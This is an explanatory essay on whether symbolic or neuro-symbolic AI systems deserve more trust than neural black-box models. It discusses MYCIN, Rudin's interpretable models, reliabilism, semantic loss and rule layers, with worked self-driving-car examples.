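# Does symbolic rule-following make AI systems more trustworthy than neural black-box models? The argument and its weak points

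## Rule-following systems, neural black boxes and what it means to deserve trust

Artificial intelligence has two old traditions for getting machines to reach conclusions. In symbolic AI, people write what they know as explicit rules about named things, and a program applies them. Neural networks learn from examples through a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs are right. Many researchers hold that a system that follows written rules deserves more trust than a network whose workings nobody can read, because people can inspect the rules and a program can enforce them. Some of these researchers build neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as among the most promising routes to reliable and trustworthy AI,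 though most of the survey is about a way it fails.

### What a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes a transformed total to the next layer. In a network for driving, the first inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the final outputs might be a score for "stop" and a score for "go". The weights start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. Training software then runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a large dataset.

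No one picks the individual weights in a neural network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to read networks' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn. What they learn can still be quite orderly. The survey describes how Zeiler and Fergus looked inside an image network in 2014 and found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

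The owner of a finished network can inspect all its weights, but they come without labels. In the networks behind today's language models, most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). An engineer therefore can't count on finding one neuron that stands for pedestrians and watching it, though a few neurons do stand for one thing. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If a layer has a thousand neurons and the task rewards keeping track of fifty thousand features, there aren't enough neurons to give each feature its own. Each feature becomes a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

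A black-box model, here usually a neural network, is one whose route from input to output people cannot work out by looking at its parts. Researchers have tools that find real structure in the patterns inside such models, but Barez and colleagues describe the tools' limits at length. Many of the features that the tools extract may play no part in causing the output. An analysis can find one pathway that matters and miss others that do the same job. Even a correct account of a mechanism does not ensure that anyone can control the behaviour it produces. The phrase "black box" therefore describes the present state of human understanding, which may improve.

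### Rules, and the expert systems built from them

A symbolic rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", where a person can name the conditions and the conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example from MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Under Rule 009, if an organism's Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test) is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. Medical experts gave the rule a rough weight of 0.8, which MYCIN's builders did not treat as a probability.

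MYCIN was an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. To identify an organism, it worked backwards, finding the rules that could establish an identity and checking their conditions. Each unsettled condition became a new goal, which the program tried to settle by applying further rules or prompting the physician for an answer. It stored the whole search as a tree, so users could trace how it reached any conclusion.

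Scott and colleagues reproduce a consultation in which the program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays Rule 037, which concludes that the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae if four conditions hold. Three are already met (the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen), and the fourth is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. A second WHY shows the higher goal, which is to use the family to identify the exact organism. The command HOW shows the evidence behind a finding. The finding about oxygen came from Rule 027. The Gram stain came from the physician, so the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered. Every line of reasoning ends in either a rule that an expert approved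 or a fact that someone typed in.

MYCIN also gave good advice. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN builders' own book, describes a test in which outside specialists rated recommendations from the program and from Stanford physicians on randomly selected hard cases. The specialists disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's infectious-disease experts. The program reached that level with about 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables.

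No hospital ward ever used MYCIN, and the team stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. Some of the reasons were practical. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and hospitals did not own the kind of computer that MYCIN ran on. The deeper problem was writing the rules. The builders came to see the transfer of knowledge from experts into rules as "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Experts had to watch the program handle particular cases, object, and revise, because they could not simply dictate what they knew. When experts used different concepts, the team had no tool for reconciling them, and the best remedy it found was to appoint one person as "czar" of the knowledge base.

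The other problem was brittleness. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used the word for programs that are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and that usually do not recognise their own limitations. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines to MYCIN, which recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. This error did not require a faulty rule. MYCIN had symbols for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for death. It also answered "unrecognized response" when given the name of a bacterium that was not on its list. McCarthy granted that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, which means the program was safe when used by somebody with the knowledge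 it lacked.

A few researchers still believed that more rules would solve this, but most gave up. *Neurosymbolic AI*, a feature from the early 2020s in Communications of the ACM, quotes Asim Munawar of IBM on encoding all human knowledge by hand: "That has been tried and failed." Neural networks had also disappointed people in the 1980s and 1990s. They came back in the early 2010s, when huge datasets and much faster computers became available, but they had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY and HOW.

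### Putting a network and rules together

A rule about pedestrians cannot be applied directly to pixels. The system must first detect whether the image contains a pedestrian, which neural networks do well but nobody has managed to write down as rules. The basic neuro-symbolic system therefore has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that turns raw input, such as an image, into concepts, which are human-named properties such as "pedestrian" or "red light". The rule layer then applies fixed rules to those concepts to produce the output.

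Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a car, in a simplified version of a research dataset of dashcam images. The car has to stop if it detects a red light or a pedestrian, and it may go if it detects neither. Suppose that for one image the concept extractor puts the probability of a red light at 0.9 and that of a pedestrian at 0.2, and that the system treats the two as independent. A rule layer that works with probabilities adds up every combination in which the rule requires a stop:

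- red light and pedestrian: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- red light only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- pedestrian only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The total is 0.92, so the car stops. The remaining 0.08 is the probability of no light and no pedestrian, the only combination in which the car may drive on.

Inside the program, "red light" is only a name that a programmer gave to one of the network's outputs. Grounding is the link between such a symbol and the thing in the world it names. Training does not guarantee that link, because the examples usually record the right action but not which concepts were in the picture, since having people label them is expensive. A system can therefore follow the rules and give correct outputs while its concepts have the wrong meanings, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. To detect this, researchers measure label accuracy, which is how often the final output is right, separately from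 concept accuracy, which is how often the intermediate concepts are right.

Engineers can apply rules to a network in several ways. They can add a penalty to the network's training error whenever its outputs conflict with the rules, then leave the rules out once training is over. They can build the rules in as a final layer, as in the car above, so that every answer passes through them. They can also leave the network as it is and add a checker that blocks or repairs any output that breaks the specification, the formal statement of what the system must or must not do. A checker that guards actions is often called a shield. With a language model, they can have the model translate a question into formal logic or code, a step called formalisation, and pass the result to a solver or proof checker that works out or verifies the consequences mechanically.

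In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress that a penalty only encourages a system to comply with rules, which is different from enforcing compliance while the system runs. They also point out that solvers and proof checkers are already central to the development of the leading neural models. For many current systems, it is therefore more useful to ask which steps the rules govern than whether the system is neural or symbolic.

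### Being trusted and deserving trust

According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is an attitude of the person relying on something, that trustworthiness is a property of the thing relied on, and that both depend on the task and the situation. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) make this dependence precise in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. On their account, a model is trustworthy only with respect to a "contract", a stated behaviour that it can maintain, and talk of trust without a stated contract is too vague to assess.

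A user's trust is warranted, in their terms, if the model's trustworthiness causes it. One could test this by making the model worse without telling users and seeing whether their trust falls. If it doesn't, something else was causing it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a user who judges by the interface will often be right, but would go on trusting the product if the model got worse. A neat display of rules might win trust in the same way. In what follows, "trustworthy" means deserving reliance for a given task, whether or not users trust the system.

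The European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list seven requirements, which range from human oversight and privacy to environmental well-being. Agiollo and Omicini, in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, find these requirements too general to measure and adapt each one to systems that combine neural networks with rules. They warn that such a system can inherit faults from both parts. The dispute over rules is mostly about four narrower properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

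Accuracy is how often the output is right, which for the car means how often it stops when it should and goes when it may. Even this simple property needs a contract. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that gets half of all yes-or-no cases right, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows which kinds of cases the model tends to get right, a user can sensibly rely on it for those.

Validity means that the output is consistent with the rules, given the concepts that the system detected. The output may still be false or unwise, much as a valid argument in logic may start from false premises. If mud covers the camera and the concept extractor reports no red light and no pedestrian, the car drives on and still obeys its rule. Conversely, a network trained with the rule only as a penalty might mistake a man on a poster for a pedestrian and still output "go", which would break the rule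 but be the right action.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing under new or hostile conditions, such as snow at night, a sticker on a traffic light, or training images that an attacker has altered. The EU guidelines list accuracy and resilience to attack under one heading, but high accuracy on familiar cases is weak evidence of how a system will handle unfamiliar ones. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier, which can do very well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with rarer features. Rules do not remove the problem, since, as Marra and colleagues note, a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

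The last property is having reasons that people can check. This requires a faithful explanation, meaning an account of what actually produced the output rather than a plausible story about it, and a reader who can judge the reasons. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree, a model made up of a short series of simple questions. Anyone can follow it, but on a specialist problem a layperson doesn't know what good reasoning would look like, so following it gives them no grounds for trust. With the car, the rule is easy to judge, and the trace "red light, 0.9; therefore stop" faithfully records what the rule layer did, but not how the network arrived at 0.9.

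## The argument for trusting systems that obey explicit rules, step by step

Supporters of rule-following systems rarely set out their case in full, but most versions of it come down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some high-stakes decisions have to respect rules that people already know.
2. A neural network on its own gives no assurance that it will respect them.
3. A system that applies the rules explicitly does give that assurance.
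4. People can inspect the steps of such a system and correct them.
5. For these decisions, therefore, the rule-following system deserves more trust.

Ian Horrocks, a professor of computer science at Oxford, defends nearly all of this in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge*, a June 2026 opinion article about driverless cars in London. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells rule-based reasoning software. Larkin (2026) reports in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* that the company is working with FORVIA HELLA's Ignite to combine explainable AI with machine-readable traffic laws. Horrocks therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the article reports no tests, so the argument depends entirely on its reasoning.

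### The premises and the people who hold them

The known rules Horrocks has in mind are traffic laws. A Level 4 car drives itself without a human standing by, and legal liability passes from the driver to the manufacturer. Manufacturers and regulators then need evidence that the car follows local road rules. Horrocks cites reports of driverless cars entering a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden and repeatedly turning into a no-through road in Shoreditch.

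The premise covers only decisions for which someone has written rules. Traffic law is one example, and few people would deny that cars should obey it. But no one has a rule for whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour, so the argument doesn't apply to decisions like that.

Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of purely neural AI, argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that neural networks give no assurance that they will obey constraints. Networks spread probability over the possible outcomes, some of which may violate those constraints. Suppose that at a red light a driving network gives "stop" a probability of 0.97 and "go" 0.03. Training on careful drivers lowers the second number, but nothing in the arithmetic forces it to zero, and it may rise on an unfamiliar image. This shows little about how often networks break constraints, since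 a network might stop at every red light it ever meets even though nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

Horrocks proposes using explicit rules in a supervisory layer that checks each manoeuvre against traffic law before the car carries it out. Belle and Marcus call neuro-symbolic methods "the most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They also concede that a rule used only as a training penalty may not hold after training, and cite evidence that networks can learn something other than what their designers intended. They warn that neuro-symbolic AI is not "a magic solution for trustworthiness". Explicit rules therefore provide assurance only when a system applies them while it runs, and even then the assurance covers only validity.

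Rules look most attractive when engineers need to inspect or correct a system. In most American states a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, while in Britain a red light forbids any turn. An engineer who brought an American self-driving car with a rule layer to London could delete one rule. With a purely neural car, the engineer would have to gather British examples, retrain the network and test whether the car still turned on red. Horrocks makes this argument about adapting cars to different countries, and adds that engineers can trace a decision back to the rules that produced it.

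*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) extends the idea by treating symbols as a shared language in which a system can report its reasons and people can give it advice, though it acknowledges that symbolic reasoning is brittle when information is incomplete. Evidence that this benefits users is limited. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that used symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks. The studies often reported traceable reasoning, but few tested explanations on people, and their measures of success varied too much for easy comparison.

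### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The most influential argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, though it isn't about neuro-symbolic systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues against deploying a black-box model and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. Such an explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the original, and nobody would need the black box. If the explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users don't know which those are.

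Even when the two models make the same predictions, they may arrive at them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that includes race can match the tool's predictions without describing how the tool makes them.

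Her remedy is to use a model that people can read in the first place. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, and Rudin calls it a myth that this must be so. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, working from data on Broward County, Florida, produced this list instead:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
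- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

CORELS does not look for the most accurate list of any length. It looks for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the amount of accuracy that the user would give up to have one rule fewer. Take λ = 0.01 and suppose, purely for illustration, that the best three-rule list gets 33% of past cases wrong. Its score is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A ten-rule list would need an error rate below 26% to beat it. The number of possible lists is astronomical, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

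A short list also reduces the chance of clerical error. Rudin supposes that people mistype 1% of the entries on a COMPAS survey. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%.

The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it from surveys, and it is a black box because the company keeps it secret. Rudin thinks, from its documentation, that people could understand it if it were published. COMPAS uses 130 factors and carries a licence fee, yet it was not visibly more accurate than three rules. The comparison doesn't test those rules against deep learning.

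Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results mattered more, because it let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The best predictors were simple models with meaningful inputs. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable model that added up a separate contribution from each input. She reports no difference in performance between the readable and the black-box entries, and her team's model won a prize.

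Rudin offers a theory to explain why, in her experience, accurate readable models exist in so many fields. She argues that a finite set of data usually allows many different models that perform almost equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She doesn't claim that nature itself is simple. Even if her theory is right, finding the simple model may be very hard.

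### Does readability cost accuracy?

Researchers still disagree about whether interpretability comes at the expense of accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026), a study of how to choose inputs that users understand, describes the trade-off as contentious, partly because the field has no objective measure of how interpretable a model is. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) instead reports that accuracy and interpretability tend to move in opposite directions. In its account, rule sets and decision trees are easy to read but often do worse on complex tasks, while deep networks often do better on those tasks but are hard to read.

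Measured differences in accuracy between readable and opaque models are often small. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque combinations of many models were more accurate than single decision trees and rule lists, but the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model was limited. The same review describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off. That study does not fully support either side, because it also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

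Newer readable models may be closing any accuracy gap with black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network for tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet) whose internal features people can interpret. It beat older readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, and on two of them it matched every black-box model in the main comparison. On another dataset, some rival networks did better. These results are encouraging for Rudin's programme, but they also mean that the older readable models had been losing accuracy on most of those datasets.

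Readable models can also take more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin had already acknowledged this drawback. She also accepts that readable models demand expertise that many organisations lack, but thinks a flawed model would be worse in a high-stakes setting.

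Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of data is specified. Rudin makes her strongest claim for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a person's age or number of prior offences. *Transparent AI* (2025) likewise finds readable models competitive where relationships are simple or well understood, and says the performance gap is likely to be larger for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. A camera image is high-dimensional, and no single pixel is meaningful on its own. For images, Rudin recommends neural networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

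That network has no logical rules, and the FICO model was a sum. Rudin defends readable models in general, many of which are not neuro-symbolic. A readable model also doesn't have to obey any rule that people set in advance. The Florida list was learned from data, and its first line treats men and women differently, which a legislature might forbid. Anyone can see that line and object to it, but nothing in CORELS would have prevented it. Her argument therefore supports the premise about inspection and correction but does not bear on the one about assurance. It also applies awkwardly to the neuro-symbolic car, because anyone can read the car's rule layer, but its concept extractor is the sort of network she warns against.

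Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make companies report how well readable methods do on the same task. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, cites the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril's view that legislators could impose such a rule. Kayser-Bril thinks the obstacle is commercial, because nobody will pay for a few conditions that people can apply in their heads.

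### Trust based on a tested record

The main philosophical rival to this argument holds that people can have good reason to trust a process they don't understand if it has proved reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) develop this idea for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. They define a process as opaque to a person who cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Many simulations have far too many steps for anyone to check, so if trust required checking them all, scientists would have no good reason to believe the results of those simulations.

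Durán and Formanek start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A good cup of coffee from an unreliable machine is luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too. They call their version computational reliabilism. Unlike Goldman's, it requires a scientist who relies on a test of a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking that the test is reliable. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

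They name four sources of reliability. The first and strongest is verification and validation, which they treat together. Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares the results with the real world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers look for results that several differently built models share. One of their examples compares two epidemic simulations, one that represented the individual people of Italy and one that worked with whole populations. The third is a history of successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which is weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

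*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning, against the view that justification requires exposing an algorithm's internal workings. But some of the support is harder to get in machine learning. A programmer can check a climate simulation's code against the equations physicists wrote down, but nobody has equations for what a pedestrian looks like. An engineer can verify that the training software works as intended, but has nothing comparable to check the finished network against, and so has to rely much more on validation.

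This position is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades while its mechanism remains uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Medical ethicists who distrust the demand for explainable AI cite such cases to argue that careful testing matters more than a plausible mechanism. If a hospital picks the readable model over a more accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed. These ethicists would instead approve a system only for the task on which it has done well, test it against standard care and keep auditing it.

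One example can support either side. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network was the most accurate of several models at predicting death from pneumonia, but it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The network would have been dangerous if used to decide who needed urgent treatment. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and change. A defender of tested reliability can answer that the network's predictions were right for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it for a different question, and testing it on that question would have exposed the problem. But someone has to suspect that the question is different before testing it, and the suspicion arose here because people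 could read the model.

The standard reply is that a record of success covers only conditions like those in the test. Durán and Formanek themselves say that a reliable process is likely to be reliable again "in a similar situation", and with an opaque model it can be hard to know which similarities matter. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. Using that word could have raised the network's score in a test at the same hospitals. New equipment might then cause its accuracy to drop for reasons unrelated to the patients' lungs.

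Testing can also miss rare failures, even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a driving network has met 10,000 red lights in testing and stopped at every one. If its true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of producing that perfect record (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). The test can't confidently rule out rates slightly below that, so a fleet that met a million red lights a day could run nearly 300 of them. A rule that blocks "go" whenever the system detects a red light removes one source of these failures without any testing of outcomes, but it doesn't help when the system fails to detect the light.

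Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions the use of computational reliabilism to justify trust in machine learning. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people already judge machine learning by its reliability without saying so, but that morally justifying machine learning requires something more. For example, a prisoner whom a model has helped to keep in jail may be owed reasons, however accurate the model is on average. Defenders of reliabilism can accept this. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* claims only that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can overturn. The 2026 paper applies this idea to teams of people and AI systems.

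In practice, people seldom have to choose between rules and a tested record. The neuro-symbolic car's written rules cover only the last step of its decision. The earlier steps rely on a concept extractor that no one can read, so a manufacturer who wants people to trust it must show how often it detects pedestrians and red lights correctly, and in what conditions.

### Opaque machines and opaque people

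Some defenders of black-box models accuse their critics of a double standard. A doctor who treats a patient unlike those in the clinical trials relies on associations built up over years of practice, and often can't say exactly which ones. Two equally qualified doctors may disagree about the same patient. When people do give reasons, they may be constructing them afterwards. If patients may trust doctors despite all this, it seems unfair to require a machine to explain its answers. A machine is also easier to test, because engineers can run it on thousands of stored cases and compare its answers with the known outcomes.

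The charge is fair against anyone who would reject an accurate network for a less accurate human solely because the network is opaque. It does not apply to Rudin's proposed law, which covers only cases where a readable model does equally well. People have to accept opaque doctors, but this does not justify using an opaque program when a readable one performs as well.

Doctors also differ from software in ways that have little to do with opacity. A patient can question a doctor, and a regulator can take away the doctor's licence. Rudin complains that companies profit from predictive models without necessarily answering for individual predictions, so a prisoner may serve extra years because of a data-entry error while the company loses nothing. Doctors also share much of their common sense with their patients. These differences are reasons to be more careful with machines, but readable rules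 don't supply common sense, as MYCIN's advice on cholera showed.

### From obeying a rule to reasoning by it

The argument depends most heavily on a step that its supporters seldom state, which is the inference that a system whose output obeys the rules also reasons as its rules say. This inference is needed to get from the premise about assurance to the premise about inspection. The first premise is about outputs, namely that the car will not do what the rules forbid, given what it has detected. The second is about reasons, because an engineer who reads the trace is supposed to learn why the car acted.

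The supervisory layer that Horrocks recommends shows how the inference can fail. Suppose a neural network decides to overtake a bus, and the layer checks the manoeuvre against traffic law and allows it. The log will correctly show that overtaking was legal, but not why the network chose to overtake. The cause might have been a clear road ahead or a reflection in the bus's rear window. Horrocks writes of a vehicle that can "justify its actions". This one can in a sense, but its justification is compatible with almost any cause, including one that will produce a crash on another day.

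Making the rules part of the decision helps, because the car then stops as a result of applying the rule about pedestrians. But the rule can't establish whether an actual pedestrian caused the stop, because that depends on what led the network to classify something as a pedestrian.

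## How rules are enforced on a neural network, and what is guaranteed

Engineers can train a neural network to usually obey a rule, or they can add a barrier that blocks outputs that break it. A network that has learned a rule well may still break it on the next input, and nobody will notice if nothing checks the output. A barrier provides a guarantee, but it covers less than the word suggests.

### A penalty during training

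The weakest method changes only the error that the training software tries to reduce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived a widely used version. Suppose that a network gives a probability to each of several yes-or-no items, and that a logical rule allows some combinations of those items and forbids the rest. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is

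−log Σₓ Πᵢ P(xᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination x that the rule allows. Within each combination, P(xᵢ) is the network's probability for item i if the combination makes that item true, and one minus that probability if it makes the item false. The sum is therefore the chance of getting an allowed combination by drawing each item at random with the network's probabilities. The loss is zero when that chance is 1 and grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

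Take the car from earlier, but with a network that outputs three probabilities directly: 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian, and a third for "stop". The chance of at least one hazard is again 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. With "stop" at 0.97, the chance of an allowed combination is 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.03 ≈ 0.89, and the loss is about 0.11. With "stop" at 0.03, the chance falls to about 0.11 and the loss rises to about 2.25. Training software adds this penalty to the ordinary error:

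existing loss + w × semantic loss

where w is a weight that the engineers choose.

The penalty can be very useful because it needs no labels, so a network can learn from it on unlabelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits when only 100 of the training images had labels, and it got 78.5% of the test images right. When they added a penalty for the rule that each image shows exactly one digit, accuracy rose to 98.4%, because the penalty pushed the network to assign a high probability to a single digit for each unlabelled image.

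But the penalty can't assure compliance, because training minimizes the two terms together and can leave a small penalty in place if that lowers the error elsewhere. A rare violation adds very little to the average loss, only about 0.0002 if the driving network breaks the rule on one training image in 10,000 with a loss of 2.25. Marconato and colleagues point out that even a network that never breaks the rule on the training images may break it on new ones. The penalty acts only during training, and the finished network computes its outputs without the rule.

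### A layer that applies the rules every time

A rule layer stays in place after training. One of the best-known examples is DeepProbLog, a programming language in which a logic program can treat a network's outputs as the probabilities of facts. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, define the probability of a conclusion as the total probability of all the possible worlds in which it holds. For a system with a concept extractor, this becomes

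P(y | x) = Σ_c allowed(c, y) × P(c | x)

Here x is the image, y is an output such as "stop", and c runs over every combination of concepts. The term allowed(c, y) is 1 if the rules permit output y with those concepts and 0 if they don't. For the car, the probabilities of the combinations that go with "stop" again add up to 0.92, but the network no longer predicts "stop" separately. The rule determines its probability from the other two.

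Manhaeve and colleagues illustrate the method with addition. The program receives two images of handwritten digits and calculates the probability that the digits add up to 1. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second 0.2 and 0.6. The digits can add up to 1 as 0 + 1 or 1 + 0, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50. The training examples were labelled only with the sums, not the individual digits. The training software calculated how much a small change in each digit's probability would alter the probability of the correct sum, and adjusted the network accordingly.

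By the same calculation for the car, raising the probability of a red light by 0.01 raises the probability of "stop" by 0.008. An equal increase for a pedestrian raises it by only 0.001, because the probability of a red light is already high. An image labelled "stop" therefore trains the red-light detector much more than the pedestrian detector, whichever hazard it contains.

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) describes a related design. A network spreads probability over complete outputs, and a layer multiplies each output's probability by 1 if the rules allow it and by 0 if they don't, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Multiplying by 0 provides the guarantee, because it leaves forbidden outputs with no probability. For example, if a driving network gives "go" a probability of 0.03 at a red light that the car has detected,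 the layer reduces that to 0 and raises "stop" to 1.

### What the guarantee covers

A rule layer guarantees that no output will violate the specification, given the concepts that the system detected. This holds for every input, including images unlike anything in the training data. It requires that the software apply the rules exactly and that the rules not contradict one another. The guarantee is useful on the road only if the rules are also the right ones and the system's symbols mean what their names suggest.

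*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a new rule layer and proves that its outputs satisfy any consistent set of rules, whatever network it is attached to. The guarantee holds even for an untrained network with random weights, so perfect compliance is no evidence that a network recognizes images accurately.

Suppose the car meets the same red light again, but low sun washes out the image and the concept extractor gives the red light a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. The probability of a pedestrian is still 0.2. The chance of at least one hazard is now 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, so "go" gets 0.72. The car drives through the red light, even though the rule hasn't changed and the inference is just as sound as before.

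Small errors in detection also accumulate. Konathala and colleagues tested their layer on sums of handwritten digits, where the rule is ordinary arithmetic. Their reference point was a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly. Its chance of reading all n digits correctly is 0.995ⁿ, which is about 92% for 16 digits, 28% for 256 and 0.6% for 1,024. Sums of 1,024 digits would therefore almost always be wrong, even though every addition was correct.

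Uncertain detections also make the phrase "given the detected concepts" ambiguous. Suppose the extractor assigns a probability of 0.4 each to a red light and a pedestrian. The most likely combination is that neither is there, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But the other three combinations all require a stop, and their probabilities add up to 0.64. A DeepProbLog-style car acts on that total, so it stops even though the most likely combination is a clear road.

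A car using Logic Tensor Networks, another family of systems, would drive on. As Marconato and colleagues describe them, these systems first pick the most probable combination of concepts and then choose the output that best fits the rules. Both cars follow the traffic rule but do opposite things on the same evidence. The rule also doesn't specify how likely a hazard must be before the car stops. If the threshold is one half, a car will drive on when there is a 45% chance that it should stop, and an engineer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

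The figure of 0.64 also depends on treating the two hazards as independent. If pedestrians appeared only when the light was red, the chance of at least one hazard would be 0.4. If the two never appeared together, it would be 0.8. Whether the car stops therefore depends on how the system relates the two hazards. Marra and colleagues stress that independence is a modelling choice and that other neuro-symbolic systems represent such dependencies, but many simple ones don't.

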